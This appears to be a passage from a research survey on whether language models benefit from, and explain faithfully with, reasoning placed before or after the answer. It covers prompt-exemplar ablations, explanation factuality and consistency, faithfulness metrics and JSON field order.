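The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that Lampinen and colleagues found in 2022 that explanations placed after the answers in a prompt can improve few-shot performance, and that the benefits depend on the model's scale and the quality of the explanations.

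### Experiments that change the explanations

If explanations help because of their content, changing that content should reduce the benefit. Several studies have tested this, but mostly with the explanation before the answer. They can show which properties of an explanation matter when the model writes its own before answering, but not whether the same properties matter when it only reads the explanations in the prompt.

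*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* rewrote the reasoning in every exemplar by hand and tested the resulting prompts on 800 GSM8K problems. In one exemplar, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid reasoning adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version calculates that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach the same 39. The irrelevant version is about the length of someone's hair and uses different numbers.

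| Model | Answer-only | Valid reasoning | Invalid reasoning | Irrelevant reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 11.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 16.2 |
| PaLM | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 16.4 |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 64.5 |

With text-davinci-002 on GSM8K, invalid reasoning kept 73% of the gain that valid reasoning produced over the answer-only score. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 factual questions that each need more than one fact, it kept 76%. The paper gives a higher figure, over 80–90%, because it compares total scores, which include what the model scores without any reasoning. On GSM8K, the total was 39.5 with invalid reasoning, which is 81% of the 48.5 with valid reasoning.

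When the models reached the right answer after reading invalid exemplars, their reasoning was almost always valid. The researchers concluded that the models had already learned the relevant skills in training, and that the exemplars mainly showed what form the output should take. The Flan-PaLM results support this. Google had already trained that model to write chains of thought for both kinds of task, and none of the changes affected it much.

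Irrelevant exemplars did harm largely by leading the model to write irrelevant reasoning of its own. In 15 of the 20 replies that the researchers checked, text-davinci-002 wrote reasoning that had nothing to do with the question, often about cats and dogs or passengers and buses. If the model answered first, it would write this reasoning only after its answer, so the same exemplars might do less harm. The irrelevant version also changed the exemplars' final answers (from 39 to 21 in the chocolate problem), so the reasoning was not its only flaw.

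In *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022) altered explanations on three controlled tasks and found that both the sequence of computations and the ordinary language around it contributed to accuracy. This doesn't show how much either part would help a model that answers first.

### Swapped and foreign explanations in newer models

In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B. Each prompt had six exemplars, chosen from questions the model had got wrong without exemplars. The explanations came from people, the tested model itself, GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini.

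The study is not a clean test of order. In the printed template for a model's own explanations, the instruction puts the answer first, but the exemplars below it put the explanation first. In the replies printed in the paper, Llama-8B explained first and Llama-70B answered first. The prompts with explanations from GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini don't have this conflict, because both the instruction and the exemplars put the explanation first.

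The conflict may have affected the scores. On GSM8K, Llama-70B scored 55.2% with its own explanations in the prompt and 87.1% with GPT-4o-mini's. Poorer explanations could account for some of the gap, but so could a tendency to answer before working through the problem. The only printed reply is from a different dataset and isn't enough to show whether this happened on GSM8K.

To test whether an explanation must fit its exemplar, Dhaini and colleagues kept the questions and answers fixed and swapped explanations between exemplars from the same dataset. They published how much the score dropped compared with matched explanations, but not how swapped explanations compared with none. The table shows that second comparison, using their results for the same questions and answers without explanations. The scores are for explanations by GPT-4o-mini, averaged over the four models. The last column,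 the score with swapped explanations, is the matched score minus the published drop.

| Dataset | No explanations | Matched explanations | Swapped explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions (ECQA) | 80.4 | 77.0 | 64.6 |
| e-SNLI | 73.7 | 74.3 | 58.1 |
| Spotting sarcasm (SNARKS) | 61.4 | 79.2 | 75.9 |
| Boolean expressions | 73.2 | 92.6 | 74.5 |
| Causal judgement | 62.6 | 62.6 | 54.0 |
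| GSM8K | 76.5 | 70.4 | 68.1 |

Matched explanations improved accuracy a lot on two datasets, but made little difference or slightly reduced it on the other four. On Boolean expressions, swapping the explanations removed almost all of the 19.4-point gain. A swapped explanation there may lead to "true" just before the exemplar gives the answer as "false", which could teach the model to ignore its own reasoning. On common-sense questions and e-SNLI, accuracy with swapped explanations was more than 15 points lower than with no explanations.

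Sarcasm shows the opposite pattern. The models still scored 14.5 points higher with swapped explanations than with no explanations. But they scored about the same (75.2%) with no exemplars when the prompt told them to think step by step. The gain could come from writing before answering rather than from learning what sarcasm is from explanations of other sentences, so this experiment can't measure an exemplar effect.

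The size of the drop depended on the source of the explanations. Averaged over the datasets, swapping lowered accuracy by 10.2 points for GPT-4o-mini's explanations, 6.4 for o3-mini's, 5.2 for human ones (available for two datasets) and 3.8 for the model's own.

Dhaini and colleagues also used explanations from a different dataset, so a comment on sarcasm might come before the value of a Boolean expression. Accuracy fell on all six datasets, by 2.9 to 11.3 points and by 7.5 on average. On four of them, it fell less than when GPT-4o-mini's explanations were swapped within the dataset. An unrelated explanation may be easier to ignore than one that seems to fit the question but contradicts the answer, though the explanations from other datasets did not all come from GPT-4o-mini.

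### Explanations written after the answer but placed before it

A post-hoc explanation, written once the answer is known, can still be placed before the answer in a prompt. In *Self-AMPLIFY*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024) gave small models a question with its correct answer and had them explain the answer. They then put the explanation between the question and the answer and used the result as an exemplar.

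Mistral-7B's average accuracy over five datasets and two ways of choosing exemplars rose from 53.5% without explanations to 65.4% with step-by-step explanations. Some of the largest gains are hard to trust. On sarcasm, accuracy doubled from 36.1% to 72.2% in one setting, but the test had fewer than 40 questions, and the starting score was below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Explanations of any kind barely improved the average accuracy of Gemma-2B, a smaller model.

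Bhan and colleagues also tried a much less detailed explanation, a sentence that lists a few words from the question as important for the answer. As a control, they listed randomly chosen words instead. Over ten runs, Mistral-7B averaged 54.6% with random words and between 57.5% and 57.7% with words picked by one of three methods, so choosing the words by these methods raised accuracy by about three points. In the single run that produced the 65.4%, one of these methods averaged 61.1%, which is above its ten-run average, so the 65.4% may be somewhat high too.

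Explanations written with the answer already known can evidently make useful exemplars. However, the tested model wrote its own explanation before answering, so the gain combines the effect of the exemplars with the effect of writing an explanation first. There was no answer-first condition to separate the two.

### Why the results differ from the arithmetic ones

Ye and Durrett attribute the difference to the type of task. They argue that earlier successes came from "program-like" problems such as addition and running code, while their own tasks involve reasoning about a text. The sports task in the 2022 ablation doesn't fit this division, because it is hardly program-like, yet LaMDA gained 22.8 points on it by writing its reasoning first.

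It may be better to distinguish tasks by whether writing an explanation supplies something the prompt lacks. In the sports task, the model had to recall who plays which sport, and on GSM8K it had to calculate new numbers. In the synthetic task and HotpotQA, the text already contains every fact the model needs, and a good explanation mostly copies two of them. Copying them can still bring them together just before the answer, but it adds less. That would explain why the generation effects on these tasks are mostly small, though not why some are strongly negative.

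The effect also depends on the model. On the synthetic task, the exemplar effect was −1.2 points for InstructGPT and +9.1 for text-davinci-002, though both were given the same kinds of text and explanation. Ye and Durrett were reluctant to draw scientific conclusions from text-davinci-002, the newer model, because OpenAI had not published how it differed from InstructGPT. A stronger model alone isn't enough, since text-davinci-002 gained almost nothing from explanations in its prompt on HotpotQA or e-SNLI.

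Results on different tasks also show that the benefit of explanations depends on how much a task needs intermediate steps. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, reasoning-first prompts raised text-davinci-002's accuracy on GSM8K by 33.1 points. The same model's full gain was 14.9 points on the synthetic task, 6.5 on e-SNLI and 4.7 on HotpotQA. The prompts differed, but the gap is large and consistent with the limit on how many dependent steps a network can complete before it starts to answer.

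Explanations after the answer might therefore help most when a model can do a task in one pass but hasn't worked out exactly what the task is. LaMDA on GSM8K would fail the first condition, as would GPT-3 and InstructGPT on the synthetic task. HotpotQA would fail the second, because its questions are clear without explanations. Only text-davinci-002 on the synthetic task would meet both. This account fits the main results, but it is post hoc and relies heavily on one of the twelve comparisons. None of these studies tested text-davinci-002 on arithmetic with the answer first, which would have been a useful check, especially on problems with only one or two steps.

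## How reliable the explanations are in each order

A model can give the right answer and justify it with a false statement, or copy the right facts and then give an answer that doesn't follow from them. Accuracy scores don't show either problem, so Ye and Durrett also judged the explanations that their models wrote on the reading tasks. They found that the two orders tended to produce different kinds of mistakes.

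### Scoring the explanations

A program can score the explanations in the synthetic task because every question has the form "Who hangs out with a student?" and every explanation has the form "Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle". An explanation counts as factual if both of its statements appear word for word in the text. It counts as consistent if the two statements are linked by the same person, use the question's verb and profession, and lead to the model's answer.

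This rule is stricter than asking whether the answer follows from the explanation. Suppose the model writes that Thomas is a plumber and James hangs out with Thomas, so the answer is James. The answer follows, but the program marks the explanation as inconsistent because the question was about a student.

Ye and Durrett scored InstructGPT's explanations on the other two tasks by hand. To check their judgements of factuality, both scored the same 100 HotpotQA explanations. Their agreement was 0.85 by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On e-SNLI they scored only answer-first explanations, and only for consistency, because e-SNLI explanations often rely on common knowledge that isn't in the text.

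The table gives results in per cent. The last column shows how often factuality matched correctness, meaning that a factual explanation came with a right answer or a nonfactual one with a wrong answer. All figures come from a single set of exemplars, so they have no standard deviations and the accuracies differ slightly from the averages given earlier.

| Task | Model | Order | Correct | Factual | Consistent | Factuality matches correctness |
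|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | OPT | Answer-first | 39.6 | 64.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 |
| Synthetic | OPT | Reasoning-first | 30.0 | 77.2 | 47.2 | 45.6 |
| Synthetic | GPT-3 | Answer-first | 52.4 | 52.4 | 83.2 | 78.4 |
| Synthetic | GPT-3 | Reasoning-first | 46.8 | 59.2 | 64.8 | 66.8 |
| Synthetic | InstructGPT | Answer-first | 54.8 | 51.6 | 95.2 | 89.6 |
| Synthetic | InstructGPT | Reasoning-first | 58.4 | 72.8 | 64.8 | 66.5 |
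| Synthetic | text-davinci-002 | Answer-first | 81.6 | 83.2 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Synthetic | text-davinci-002 | Reasoning-first | 86.0 | 91.6 | 85.2 | 91.2 |
| HotpotQA | InstructGPT | Answer-first | 54.0 | 69.2 | 82.0 | 77.6 |
| HotpotQA | InstructGPT | Reasoning-first | 62.0 | 79.6 | 91.2 | 80.0 |
| e-SNLI | InstructGPT | Answer-first | 62.0 | – | 98.8 | – |

### Explanations that fit the answer and explanations that fit the text

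On the synthetic task, InstructGPT's answer-first explanations were consistent 95.2% of the time but factual only 51.6% of the time. Its reasoning-first explanations were less consistent (64.8%) and more factual (72.8%). The other three models showed the same pattern on this task, though the differences were smaller for text-davinci-002.

An explanation written after a wrong answer must either fail to support that answer or misstate the text, and these models usually misstated the text. In one answer-first example, Richard is a governor, Nicholas is a musician, Matthew calls Richard and Tiffany calls Nicholas. The question is who calls a governor, so the right answer is Matthew. The model answered "Tiffany, because Nicholas is a governor and Tiffany calls Nicholas." Tiffany does call Nicholas, but the explanation falsely describes him as a governor, which is the change needed to make Tiffany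 the right answer.

In the reasoning-first order, the model has not yet written an answer for the explanation to support, and it more often copied true sentences, though not always relevant ones. Only one person fits the question in this task, so a reply with a factual explanation and a wrong answer must be inconsistent. Of InstructGPT's reasoning-first replies, 58.4% had correct answers, 72.8% had factual explanations, and 66.5% had both or neither (the match rate). If B is the percentage with both, then 66.5 = 2B + 100 − 58.4 − 72.8, so B is about 49. Subtracting B from 72.8 leaves about 24% of replies with factual explanations but wrong answers. In the answer-first order, the same calculation gives under 4%. For OPT, the weakest model, about half of all reasoning-first replies combined a true explanation with a wrong answer.

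In these replies, the model may have written a sound explanation and then ignored it, or it may have explained the wrong pair of people and followed that explanation to the wrong answer. The program marks both as inconsistent, and the published totals don't separate them. The low consistency of reasoning-first explanations is therefore only weak evidence that models ignored what they had written.

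On HotpotQA, reasoning-first explanations were again more factual, but they were also more consistent (91.2% against 82.0%). One answer-first reply suggests a reason. When asked where the basketball team that Mike DiNunno plays for is based, InstructGPT answered with the team's name, "Cheshire Phoenix". It then correctly explained that DiNunno plays for the Cheshire Phoenix and that the team is based in Ellesmere Port. The explanation is factual but inconsistent with the answer, because it leads to Ellesmere Port. InstructGPT had already given its answer before it wrote the explanation, so it could not use the explanation to choose the answer.

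### Reversing the two statements

Ye and Durrett also tried the synthetic task with the two statements in each explanation swapped, so that "Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle" became "Mary hangs out with Danielle and Danielle is a student". With this change, the contrast between explaining before the answer and explaining after it almost disappeared.

| Model | Order | Factual, original wording | Factual, reversed | Consistent, original wording | Consistent, reversed |
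|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Answer-first | 52.4 | 53.2 | 83.2 | 100 |
| GPT-3 | Reasoning-first | 59.2 | 53.6 | 64.8 | 98.4 |
| InstructGPT | Answer-first | 51.6 | 52.8 | 95.2 | 98.4 |
| InstructGPT | Reasoning-first | 72.8 | 53.6 | 64.8 | 97.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | Answer-first | 83.2 | 86.0 | 96.4 | 100 |
| text-davinci-002 | Reasoning-first | 91.6 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 100 |

With the reversed wording, almost all of InstructGPT's reasoning-first explanations were consistent but only about half were factual, much like its answer-first ones. For text-davinci-002, the answer-first explanations were now more factual than the reasoning-first ones. The generation effect also changed sign, from +4.9 to −2.7 points for InstructGPT and from +5.8 to −5.2 for text-davinci-002.

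The paper doesn't explain this, but the first few words of the explanation may matter. In the original wording, the model starts by naming someone with the right profession. The text contains two students, and a model that picks the wrong one can still write a true sentence about who agrees with that student, but it won't fit the question. In the reversed wording, the model starts with the verb. If it writes that James hangs out with Thomas, it must give Thomas's profession next to follow the pattern. Because the question has just mentioned a student, the model may write "Thomas is a student", which fits the question but is false.

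A model can fit its explanation to a conclusion even when the explanation comes before the answer, because the opening of the explanation can commit the model to that conclusion in much the same way as an answer written first. How much the order matters depends partly on the wording of the exemplars.

### Using a flawed explanation to check an answer

A false explanation can mislead a reader, but it can also reveal a wrong answer. In InstructGPT's answer-first replies on the synthetic task, the factuality of the explanation matched the correctness of the answer 89.6% of the time. The percentages used earlier imply that about 93% of the answers with factual explanations were right and about 86% of those with nonfactual explanations were wrong. Consistency was of little use as a check. It matched correctness only 57.2% of the time, because almost every explanation was consistent whether the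 answer was right or wrong.

Whether the explanation was true matched whether the answer was right less often in the reasoning-first order (66.5%), where many true explanations came with wrong answers. Answer-first explanations were false more often, but they were a better guide to whether the answer was right. They nearly always supported the answer, so a wrong answer usually meant the explanation contained a false statement, which a program could find by comparing the explanation with the text.

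Ye and Durrett used this to select answers. They took up to five candidate answers from InstructGPT, each with its own explanation, and chose the first one whose explanation was factual. In the example about the governor, this method would reject Tiffany because the text never states that Nicholas is a governor. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%. Two smaller language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, stayed below 50% after training on 16 examples.

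An explanation written after an answer can still affect the final result, because an outside program can use it to choose a different answer.

The size of the gain depends on the explanations being unusually easy to check. The text states every relevant fact in a fixed form, so an explanation can be checked by looking for identical sentences, and a factual explanation that fits the question proves the answer right. Most explanations can't be checked this way.

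### A calibrator based on word overlap

For the more realistic tasks, Ye and Durrett replaced the exact check with a rough score and used it in a calibrator, a small model that adjusts the language model's probabilities:

p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

On e-SNLI, p is a list of the three probabilities that InstructGPT gives to "true", "false" and "neither", and v is the score for its explanation. The calibrator joins them into one list of four numbers, multiplies it by a weight matrix W and adds a constant b for each label. Softmax then turns the three results into probabilities. Training W and b requires labelled examples but no human explanations. The linear correction described earlier has the same form but leaves out v.

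The score v is the share of the explanation's words that also appear in the premise, the first of the two sentences. For the premise about a person in black who is bowling, the explanation "not every person is a girl" has six words, of which "person" and "a" appear in the premise, so v = 2/6. The score is only a rough guide to quality. Another premise describes two construction workers talking in a truck. InstructGPT labelled the statement that two people are outside a truck as true, with the explanation "two people are outside a truck". That explanation is false, but three of its six words appear in the premise, so it scores higher than the sound explanation in the bowling example.

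The calibrator still improved accuracy. The table gives the mean over five sets of examples, in per cent. The prompt always contained 32 examples, and only the calibrator used any further labels.

| Prompt and calibrator | 32 labels | 64 labels | 96 labels | 128 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, probabilities | 61.9 | 62.4 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| Answer-first, probabilities | 64.4 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
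| Answer-first, probabilities and overlap | 64.2 | 65.8 | 67.6 | 68.5 |

With 128 labels, accuracy reached 68.5%, compared with 56.8% for the answer-only prompt without a calibrator. Including explanations in the prompt and applying the linear correction together accounted for 8.6 of the 11.7 points gained, and checking the explanations with the overlap score added the other 3.1.

Even those 3.1 points may not come from detecting bad explanations. The formula adds an amount to each label's score that depends on v but not on which label InstructGPT preferred, so low overlap can't make the calibrator lower the score of whichever answer the model gave. The calibrator can only learn that low overlap makes a particular label more likely, perhaps because people and models use different words to explain "neither" than to explain "true".

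This objection doesn't apply to HotpotQA, where the calibrator adjusts a single number, the model's confidence in its answer. The aim was to decide which questions to leave unanswered, so Ye and Durrett measured the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered. A higher score means the model was more confident when it was right. The calibrator used 64 labelled examples and an overlap score based on the explanation's least supported sentence. It raised the area from 64.4 to 68.8 in the reasoning-first order and from 58.4 to 62.6 in the answer-first order. Both gains are modest, since the standard deviations were about 3 points.

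### Faithfulness under changes to the question

A false explanation can still be faithful. The model may have invented the claim that Nicholas was a governor to justify its answer, or it may have misread the text and chosen Tiffany because of that mistake. Checking whether an explanation is true can't distinguish these cases, so later researchers have tried to measure faithfulness more directly.

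In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) call the property defined earlier explanatory faithfulness. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning. Explanations written after the answer can have only explanatory faithfulness, so a fair comparison of the two orders has to measure that.

Atanasova and colleagues proposed a counterfactual test of faithfulness in 2023. A program inserts a random adjective or adverb into the question. If the model's label changes, the new word evidently mattered, and an explanation that doesn't mention it counts as unfaithful. The test's weakness is that a model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question as its explanation.

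Siegel and colleagues therefore tested whether explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. They measured a word's influence as half the sum of the absolute changes in the label probabilities when the word is inserted, which ranges from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. In one example, four horses pull a carriage and the model must judge whether they are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" had an influence of 0.7, and the model then explained that the horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny. The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between a word's influence and whether the explanation mentions it, so random mentions would give 0.

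The experiments used three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, with 20 exemplars in each prompt. The tasks were e-SNLI, ECQA's common-sense questions, and ComVE, in which the model must identify which of two sentences violates common sense.

| Task | 7B, answer-first | 7B, reasoning-first | 13B, answer-first | 13B, reasoning-first | 70B, answer-first | 70B, reasoning-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.245 | 0.141 | 0.227 | 0.189 | 0.411 | 0.304 |
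| ECQA | 0.047 | 0.065 | 0.055 | 0.036 | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| ComVE | 0.040 | 0.125 | 0.036 | 0.201 | 0.172 | 0.238 |

Which order scored higher depended on the task. For all three models, answer-first explanations scored higher on e-SNLI and reasoning-first explanations scored higher on ComVE. On ECQA, every score was close to zero because the explanations repeated much of the question whether or not the words mattered. The original counterfactual test favoured the same order on e-SNLI and ComVE.

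On e-SNLI, the answer-first order was also more accurate. The largest model scored 85.5% when it answered first and 74.9% when it explained first, so part of the answer-first order's higher faithfulness may reflect a better grasp of the task. In a follow-up with 75 models, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), every measure of faithfulness rose with accuracy. Faithfulness also rose with size within each model family.

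The follow-up ran every model in both orders, but its main findings concern model size and explanation length. It also found two reasons to be cautious when comparing the orders. Models gave more extreme probabilities when they explained first, so an inserted word less often had an intermediate influence. The correlation was also biased towards short explanations, because very few insertions changed the answer and a longer explanation was more likely to mention an inserted word that hadn't changed it. If a model writes longer explanations in one order, that alone can change its score.

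The follow-up's discussion of results raises a more basic doubt. On a common-sense task, the most convincing human explanation may also describe the best way to solve the problem. A capable model that has only learned to write convincing explanations would then score well without reporting its own process, whether the explanation comes before or after the answer.

### Comparing which words the answer and explanation use

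Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that tests of this kind measure whether a model's outputs agree with one another, not whether its explanations are faithful. The tests change the input and compare outputs, so a model could pass while using separate internal processes to answer and to explain.

Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each word of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that estimates a word's contribution by hiding different combinations of words and averaging how much that word's presence changes the output. The score is the cosine similarity between the list of contributions to the answer and the list for the explanation. It is 1 if the lists have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are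 opposite. In the earlier melon problem, the score would be high if "3", "7" and "10" contributed most to both the answer and the explanation.

The tests covered 11 models with downloadable weights, from GPT-2 to the 40-billion-parameter Falcon, using 100 items per task and no exemplars. The next table shows the scores for three of the five tasks, averaged over the models.

| Task | Explanation after the answer | Reasoning before the answer |
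|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Resolving ambiguous pronouns | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| ComVE | 0.03 | 0.06 |

All six averages are near zero, and neither order is reliably better. The apparent advantage of reasoning first on ComVE comes from GPT-2; without that model, both orders average about 0.03. Training for chat seemed to matter more than order, since the chat versions of the Llama 2 and Mistral models usually scored higher than their base versions. Parcalabescu and Frank describe even this measure as a test of self-consistency, though one closer to the model's internal workings.

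A later study of three models that take both images and text did find an effect of order. The image contributed more to the explanation than to the answer, and this mismatch was larger when the models reasoned before answering.

Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, used a simpler kind of explanation. They asked ChatGPT whether 100 sentences from film reviews were positive or negative and had it rate the importance of every word, either before or after its verdict. They then removed the words it had rated as important and recorded how far its stated confidence fell. A larger fall suggests that those words did matter.

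The average fall seems to favour answering first, at 0.27 compared with 0.19 when ChatGPT rated the words first, but this difference probably reflects how sensitive ChatGPT's confidence was under each prompt, not the quality of its explanations. LIME, a standard method that finds important words by deleting random groups of them, had almost the same gap, with 0.27 and 0.17. Huang and colleagues similarly warn that two prompts effectively create two different models, so their scores are not comparable. However, removing the single most important word changed the verdict more often when ChatGPT rated the words first (16% of cases) than when it answered first (7%).

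### Predicting a model's behaviour from its explanations

Work from 2026 has moved towards asking whether an explanation is useful for predicting what a model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then had to predict its answer for a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provided:

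(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

GPT-5.2's explanations raised the accuracy of predictions about its behavior from 72.5% to 82.1%, about 35% of the possible 27.5-point gain. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations carried some information about how it would behave.

Mayne and colleagues randomized whether the answer or the explanation came first, so their main figures average over both orders and can't show which is more informative. They also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. These borrowed explanations were almost as useful, scoring 31.7% for the GPT-5 family compared with 35.9% for the models' own. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a sensible explanation, whichever model wrote it. But the models' own explanations had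 a smaller additional advantage in all five families, which suggests that models can report something about their own decisions.

In a 2026 study of explanations in prompts, Dhaini and colleagues used a different test. The model first classifies a question with its own explanation supplied as supporting text. It then edits the explanation to support another label and, in a new session, classifies the question again with the edited version. If its answer switches to that label, the original explanation counts as faithful. The model always reads the explanation before answering in this test, even if it originally wrote the explanation after its answer. A pass therefore shows that the explanation can change the answer when it comes first, but not that it describes how the model originally decided.

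Explanations that usually help a reader can still be badly wrong in particular cases. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, between about 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong conclusion. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

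## Tests of the order in newer models, structured outputs and non-mathematical tasks

Wei et al. and Ye and Durrett used exemplars to show a model whether to write the reasoning or the answer first. An instruction such as "give the answer first, then explain" can also set the order for a model trained to follow instructions, and most newer tests use an instruction without exemplars.

The generation effect means the same thing in these tests. But the prompt no longer contains explanations, so answer-first accuracy minus answer-only accuracy now measures the effect of asking for an explanation. An instruction may also control the order less reliably than exemplars do, because a model told to answer first may reason first anyway.

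### Field order in JSON

Software that uses a language model often needs replies in a fixed format, commonly JSON, which consists of named fields and their values. A reply to the melon problem could be {"reason": "3 × 7 = 21, 21 − 10 = 11", "answer": 11}. A program that looks up fields by name works equally well if "answer" comes first, so a developer may never notice the order. But the reasoning can affect the answer only if the model writes the reasoning first.

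In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) came across this problem while testing how output formats affect accuracy. Their instructions asked for one reasoning field and one answer field. On the last-letters task, JSON mode, a setting that guarantees valid JSON, gave much worse results than asking for JSON in the prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies in JSON mode all put "answer" before "reason", so the model was answering directly and explaining afterwards. LaMDA had shown its largest generation effect on the same task.

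On classification tasks, JSON mode often matched or beat free text. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash was markedly better at choosing among 49 possible diagnoses in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format helped by limiting the possible answers.

Parsing errors, as well as the order of the fields, can lower scores under a required format. On GSM8K, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% when asked for JSON in any layout and 23.4% when the prompt specified the fields. About 60% of its JSON replies on that benchmark had parsing errors.

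### Formatting before the reasoning is finished

A required format can also lower accuracy when the answer comes last. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave models 100 competition problems from the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. The JSON instruction required the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, an approach, checked steps and finally the answer. A control prompt required the same content in ordinary prose. Instructions alone set the format, and reasoning came before the answer in every condition below, so neither constrained decoding nor the order of reasoning and answer explains these differences.

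| Model | JSON | Detailed prose | Short "think step by step" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.7 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5 | 80.7 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0 | – | 56.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.3 | 53.7 | 62.3 |

Fan attributes the losses to "premature serialization", having to write in the required format before finishing the reasoning. On this account, tracking brackets and fields competes with solving the problem, and only a model with spare capacity can do both. When the instruction let models reason freely and then convert the result to JSON, Haiku recovered about 80% of its loss and GPT-4o-mini about 87%.

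The length limit is a simpler explanation for Haiku's result, though. Under the JSON instruction, 49% of its replies reached the limit of 2,048 tokens, and most of those were wrong. With four times the limit, Haiku scored 84.0%, less than five points below its score with free reasoning. GPT-4o-mini's result is better evidence for competition, because none of its replies reached the limit and a higher limit barely helped.

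In a separate set of runs, GPT-4o-mini scored 58.3% with a short JSON schema containing one reasoning field and 59.0% with free reasoning, so JSON syntax alone was not the problem even for this model. Its accuracy fell as the schema grew longer. It was lowest, at 10%, when the model had to answer through a function call, which in practice left no room for reasoning beforehand.

The finding about spare capacity is less certain. When Fan later reran the long schema on Sonnet, accuracy was 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch, while the other conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the provider served the model, but it is now unclear whether Sonnet can handle the format. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. This net loss of seven problems is not statistically significant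 on its own.

### Comparing the two orders as a consistency check

Xie (2024), in *Order Matters in Hallucination*, gave the model each multiple-choice question twice without exemplars, asking for the answer first in one prompt and the reasoning first in the other. The idea came from a well-known error in which models answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and then give reasons for it. Claude got this comparison right under an ordinary prompt but wrong when told to answer first.

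The table shows, in per cent, the accuracy in each order and how often the two replies gave the same option. LogiQA tests logical deduction, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions.

| Model | LogiQA, answer-first | LogiQA, reasoning-first | LogiQA, same choice | TruthfulQA, answer-first | TruthfulQA, reasoning-first | TruthfulQA, same choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.5 | 72.4 | 87.0 | 83.4 | 82.6 | 89.7 |
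| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 60.4 | 62.2 | 65.8 | 71.8 | 73.4 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.0 | 65.5 | 75.9 | 69.0 | 65.6 | 74.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.7 | 61.2 | 78.1 | 63.6 | 61.3 | 79.1 |

Six of the eight generation effects are slightly negative, and none is larger than 3.4 points. On MMLU, a broad exam that includes mathematics, putting the reasoning before the answer added 2.2 points for Claude, 5.5 for Gemini and 5.7 for Llama.

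Here too, scores can barely change even when many answers do. On 1,000 LogiQA questions, Claude's scores under the two orders differ by one question, yet it chose a different option on 130. Some of those changes may have little to do with order, since sampling and small changes in wording also alter answers. Running the same prompt twice would show how many answers change when the order stays the same.

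Xie gives examples of both orders failing. Asked whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize, Claude said no when it answered first, then mentioned Wole Soyinka's 1986 prize and explained it away as an award to an individual. When it reasoned first, it found Soyinka and answered yes. Asked when to watch out for vampires, Claude correctly replied in the answer-first order that vampires aren't real. In the reasoning-first order, it also noted that they are fictional, but then went through vampire folklore as if the question were about stories.

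Xie proposes agreement between the orders as an easy measure of reliability, because models whose answers agreed more often across the two orders also tended to be more accurate. But each correlation is based on only four models, so it must exceed about 0.95 to be statistically significant, and only 6 of the 20 published correlations do. Disagreement may be more useful for flagging individual questions. On LogiQA questions where Claude's two replies disagreed, it chose correctly 45% of the time when shown both, compared with 38% for the better of the two orders.

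### True and false statements about images

The vampire reply suggests that reasoning can change which question a model answers. Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026), in *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, describe a similar problem in models that take both images and text. They collected 9,990 images from the Middle East and North Africa and paired each with one true statement and two plausible false ones. The models judged each statement separately, and the prompt template set whether the reasoning came before or after the answer.

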